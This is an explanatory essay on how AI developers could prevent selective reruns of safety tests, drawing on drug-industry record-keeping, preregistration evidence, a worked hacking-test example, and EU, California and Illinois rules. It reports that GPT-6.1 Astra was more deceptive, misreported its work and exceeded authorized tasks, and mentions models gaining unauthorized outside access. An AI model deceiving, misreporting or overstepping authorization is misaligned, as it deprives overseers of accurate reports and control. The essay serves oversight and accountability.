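In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in safety tests, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks that users had authorized without checking back for instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and telling users about its work.

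Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. OpenAI gave up the planned product and announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, when it could have looked for a more favourable snapshot or rewritten the test instructions. This is good evidence that an internal test result can stop a release at OpenAI.

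The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI follows a fixed rule. The press accounts do not name the two evaluations or give the scores, and Jain did not say what the passing threshold was or whether OpenAI had set it before testing. Comparing a model with its predecessor also differs from testing it against a specification, because the result depends on how good the predecessor was. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny at the time, after several of its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, so the decision may not show how it would treat a failure under less scrutiny.

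OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company scrapped the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards, but does not say whether 6.2 is a retrained version of 6.1. If it is, the earlier failures are part of its history, as they would be for a reprocessed batch. Passing the same two evaluations would be reassuring only if OpenAI had not trained the model to pass them. New tests of whether the model stays within its authorization and reports its work honestly would be better evidence.

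## Records and rules against selective reruns of AI tests

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the pass threshold that GPT-6.1 Astra missed was set before testing began, or how many times the model was tested. At a drug firm, an inspector would look for the answers in the written procedures and laboratory records. An AI developer could keep equivalent records with fairly little effort, because software already runs its tests and can log each run.

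### Fixing the rules before the run

The developer finishes a test protocol before the model receives the first prompt. To prevent selective reruns, the protocol has to identify the exact model version, the prompts, the number of responses to each prompt, the grader and the passing threshold. It also needs a stopping rule for whether a failed run may be followed by a second and how the two results will be combined, as in two-stage plans for inspecting batches. It should also list acceptable reasons for excluding a response, such as a server error that returns a blank page.

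A protocol kept in the developer's own files offers limited protection, since staff could rewrite it after seeing the result. To prevent this, clinical researchers preregister their studies by filing the plan in a public registry before the study begins. An AI developer can't publish its prompts without spoiling the test, but it can publish a cryptographic hash of the protocol, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Any change to the file would almost certainly produce a different string. The developer can later show the full protocol to an auditor, who recalculates the hash to check that the document hasn't changed.

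A limit on reruns should apply only to those that could turn a failure into a pass. In August 2026, OpenAI thought that its model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company then ran more evaluations and concluded that Astra had reached that level and so needed stronger safeguards. A cap on tests would only have hindered those evaluations. FDA likewise sets no limit on testing a rejected batch.

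### What registration changed in heart-disease trials

Evidence from medicine suggests that fixing the rules in advance changes results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the measure the trial was mainly meant to test. Of the 25 published from 2000 onward, all registered in advance, 2 (8 percent) did.

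The likely explanation is that researchers who have not committed to a primary outcome can choose whichever measure came out best. Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to call that measure primary, the later trials might have looked almost as successful as the earlier ones.

But registration was not the only thing that changed between the two periods. Treatment for heart disease had improved, so a new drug had less room to show a benefit, and the standards for running and reporting trials had become stricter. With only two successes in 25, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 26 percent. Even 26 percent is well below 57 percent, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop, but it is unclear how much of the drop is due to registration.

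Registration should help with AI tests too, because choosing the best of several runs is much like choosing the best of several outcomes, though this is an inference from a different field. A registered protocol commits the developer to one set of rules, but it does not reveal a run that the developer made without registering it.

### Logging every run

The test software should give each run a number when it starts and save every response as the model produces it. If someone stops a run early, the number and the partial results stay in the log. An engineer then can't quietly abandon a run that is going badly, as some drug analysts have done with sample injections.

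The log must also cover informal runs. An engineer who tries the 300 official prompts before the registered test is doing what Ava's analysts did with trial injections. One remedy is to store the prompts where only the logging software can send them to a model. Another is to compare the log with the developer's records of computer use, which show how much text each model version produced and when. A run in the usage records but not in the log needs an explanation, as a missing numbered form would in a laboratory.

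These controls can miss unofficial testing. An engineer could reword the prompts slightly, try them on several versions of the model through an ordinary chat window, and submit only the best version for official testing. The log would then accurately record a single pass. A reviewer could search the usage records for near copies of the test prompts, but would have to suspect something first.

A reviewer who does not report to the manager seeking the release should also read the log, including the failed runs, before approving the model. The reviewer should require a written reason for every exclusion and check whether the same reason would also exclude responses that helped the model pass.

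### A 300-prompt test that fails and then passes

Suppose a developer has 300 prompts that ask a model for help with hacking, and collects one response to each. The protocol allows at most 1 percent harmful responses, so the model passes a single run if three or fewer are harmful. If the developer runs the test more than once, the 1 percent limit applies to all valid responses combined.

In the first run, an automated grader flags nine responses, or 3 percent, and the model fails. Staff read the nine and find that the grader sometimes counts text quoted from the prompt as the model's own words. Six of the nine are refusals that repeat the user's request.

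The developer could now remove those six, leaving three, and declare a pass. But the same fault can also make the grader miss harmful responses, when it mistakes the model's own words for a quotation. Staff therefore correct the grader and apply it to all 300 saved responses. The corrected grader clears the six refusals and finds two harmful responses that the first one missed. The total is now five, or 1.7 percent, so the model still fails.

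The developer then decides to rerun the test without changing the model. The server crashes after 140 responses, two of them harmful. The next attempt runs to the end and also produces two harmful responses. The log looks like this:

| Entry | Responses | Harmful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run, original grader | 300 | 9 | 3.0% |
| First run, corrected grader | 300 | 5 | 1.7% |
| Second run, ended by server crash | 140 | 2 | 1.4% |
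| Third run | 300 | 2 | 0.7% |
| All valid responses, corrected grader | 740 | 9 | 1.2% |

Under the protocol the model has failed, with nine harmful responses in 740. The rate is still above 1 percent, at seven in 600, if the crashed run is left out. The developer might object to including that run because it covered only the first 140 prompts and so gives them extra weight. Someone who sees only the third run will think the model passed comfortably, but a model whose true rate is 1.5 percent would do at least as well in about 17 percent of runs, if its responses are independent.

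The third run could have supported a pass if the first had been invalid as a whole, for example if the log showed that staff had loaded the wrong model version. The remaining two runs would then give four harmful responses in 440, or 0.9 percent, which is within the limit.

For an outsider to reach either conclusion, the developer must keep:

- the protocol, with proof of its date;
- all 740 responses, with the model version and settings that produced them;
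- both versions of the grader and both sets of scores for the first run;
- the evidence of the grader's fault, including the six responses it wrongly flagged and the two it wrongly passed;
- the server's own error record, which shows that the second run ended in a crash and that nobody stopped it on purpose;
- the reason for the rerun and the name of the person who authorized it, written before the rerun began;
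- the release decision and the reviewer's account of the failed runs.

The individual responses also show which prompts drew a harmful response in both complete runs, which the totals do not. Such a prompt probably draws a harmful response most of the time, and an attacker could use it repeatedly. The developer should investigate it even if the overall rate of harmful responses is acceptable.

### What the EU, California and Illinois require

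Three public instruments now cover the safety records of the largest AI developers. None expressly requires developers to disclose or investigate every failed run, though the European one comes closest.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement powers begin on August 2, 2026 and include requesting information and recalling models.

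California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a certain amount of computing power. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Illinois modelled its SB 315 partly on California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. However, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the audits and the duty to have a safety framework until January 1, 2028.

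| Safeguard | EU code | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Measurable risk tiers, justified in a framework | Described in a published framework | Described in a published framework |
| Test results | All relevant results, to the EU's AI Office | Published summary | Published summary |
| Sample responses | At least five per relevant evaluation | Not required | Not required |
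| Limit on reruns | None | None | None |
| Outside check | External evaluators, with exceptions | Not required | Annual compliance audit |
| Retention | 10 years after release for evaluation records | Five years for redacted material | Audit report kept while the model is deployed, plus five years |

Under Measure 7.3 of the European Commission's code, a developer must report "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks" and describe how it conducted and scored the evaluations. On a natural reading, this includes the five harmful responses in the first run of the hacking test, assuming the test bears on large-scale cyberattacks, a risk named in the code. It is less clear whether the crashed run must be reported, because the developer first judges which results are relevant and may regard a run it considers invalid as irrelevant. Signatories have agreed to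 interpret the code in light of its purpose, which favours reporting both.

The developer must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples help a regulator understand a test but would seldom expose a failure. If five of 300 responses are harmful, a random sample of five has only an 8 percent chance of including a harmful one, and the regulator would need about 135 samples to raise that chance to 95 percent. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the developer must provide, without being asked, individual examples that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

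If a developer finds the risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead, and it may repeat this any number of times. The code treats reruns mainly as good practice, listing repeated evaluation under different conditions as one sign of a rigorous test. It also tells developers to look for software bugs that make a model seem less capable than it is. This search is also one-sided, but it works against the developer's interest in a reassuring result. For a test of harmful behavior, such as the hacking prompts, the equivalent would be to look for harmful responses that the grader missed.

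The code requires a root cause analysis after a serious incident but not after a failed test. A drug firm, by contrast, must investigate a failing result even if no patient has taken the product.

The two state laws require much less detail about tests. Before releasing a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A summary that gave only the 0.7 percent from the third run would technically meet this requirement. Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Leaving out two runs that together failed might well be misleading, but nobody could bring a case without access to the log.

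The hacking test would probably fall outside both laws anyway. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The kinds include cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, but not a model helping a human hacker.

Each state requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, and this may be the most useful provision for preventing selective reruns. A company that promised in its framework to log and count every run would have a legal duty to do so. But the laws allow up to 30 days to publish a changed framework and the reasons for the change, so a developer could relax a rule and release a model before disclosing the change.

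In Illinois, an outside auditor will check compliance every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on its findings. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but it can ban copying and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. If the framework requires a log of test runs, the auditor will need to see it. Otherwise, the developer could argue that a log isn't needed to judge compliance, and the auditor would have to reply that nobody can verify a summary of results without the runs behind it.

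### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own frameworks

In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. It relies instead on detailed arguments for safety, published in Risk Reports. This makes sense when the dangers are poorly understood, but it gives a developer more room to decide after testing which results matter. A full account of the tests is therefore even more important in a Risk Report than it would be with a simple pass mark.

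One of Anthropic's plans could provide such an account. Once AI can automate much of AI research, the company plans to keep logs of all critical AI-development activities and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behavior by people or models inside the company, and training that departs from its published principles. If the logs include safety tests, the company could use the same search to look for abandoned runs.

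The policy also plans for expert outside review of Risk Reports. An April 2026 update to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* authorized the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. This prevents management from picking a friendly reviewer on its own. The reviewer would still need access to the underlying records to notice a missing run.

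OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks severe risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI uses reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to help decide whether to deploy it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided overall risk did not rise. A company may have good reasons to change a requirement, but if it does so after a model fails a test, the record should also include the model's result under the old requirement.

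By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. It helps that the committee is further from the release decision than a drug firm's quality unit, but the committee can weigh only the evidence it receives. A safety case based on the third run of the hacking test could reach the wrong conclusion even if its reasoning were valid.

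The EU code takes a similar approach to independence within the company. A developer can meet its standard partly by giving responsibility for monitoring risk to an executive who does not also run research or product development.

### Reporting standards and outside evaluators

Researchers and government agencies have begun to standardize how developers describe their tests. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for describing chemical and biological evaluations, which they developed with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard includes a three-page template for explaining what an evaluation tests, how the developer ran it and how the results affected decisions. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, from choosing a benchmark to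 reporting the results.

Guidance of this kind makes it easier to judge the tests a developer reports. It might have prompted OpenAI to explain what it changed in Astra's updated alignment tests. But a reader can't tell from a well-completed template whether an earlier run is missing, so someone outside the company needs access to the log to check.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Unlike FDA's inspectors, who are present only during inspections, such evaluators could be present day to day. How much they can do about selective reruns depends on whether they may see tests that the company ran without them, including those on versions it did not release. If they see only finished results, they will know little more than a reader of the system card.

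Under the EU code, evaluators should receive, as appropriate, past evaluation results, relevant training data, the model's written reasoning and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo had three days with Astra, although other organizations also tested it. Under the code, evaluators should also reach their conclusions free from the developer's control and decide how their findings are published. OpenAI's right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to reconcile with those provisions.

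### Freedom to explore, hazardous details and ageing protocols

Researchers who look for dangers need to improvise. If they find a strange response, it makes sense to try ten variations at once, and having to register each one would slow the search. The European Commission's code itself requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behavior.

Exploratory runs need not be registered, as long as the developer does not use them as evidence that the model is safe. Harmful behavior found in these runs still counts against the model, just as a drug firm can't ignore contamination it found by accident. The developer has to label a run as exploratory before the run starts, since otherwise it could relabel any failed test afterward. Automatic logging can continue throughout because it takes no effort from the researcher.

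Full logs raise a more serious concern, because they may contain working jailbreaks, instructions for attacks or details of weapons. Publishing them would be dangerous, and even a private archive could attract thieves. But most of what the public needs, such as the number of runs, the number of failures and the reasons for exclusions, gives an attacker very little. Existing rules allow regulators and auditors to examine the dangerous parts under tighter security. Developers send the EU's AI Office a report with no redactions except those required by national security laws, and publish only a summary, if one is needed. In California and Illinois, a developer that redacts a published document must generally describe and justify the redaction, and keep the original for five years.

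A third difficulty, reflected in Anthropic's reluctance to specify tests in advance, is that AI tests go out of date quickly. A new model may solve every problem in an old test or recognize it as a test, and passing last year's protocol would then be meaningless. However, the protocol has to stay fixed only from the start of a run until the decision based on it, perhaps a few weeks, and the developer can write a better one for the next model. If the developer finds a flaw partway through, it can amend the protocol, record the date and reason, and report the results under both versions. The EU code already requires a changelog for updates to a developer's framework and model reports.

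Disclosure may also discourage testing. If every failed run brings bad publicity, a developer may run fewer tests or choose easy ones. Requiring a minimum set of tests would solve part of this problem. The rest depends on how regulators and the public treat an honest failure. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a regulator could apply the same principle to a failed run that the developer logged and investigated.
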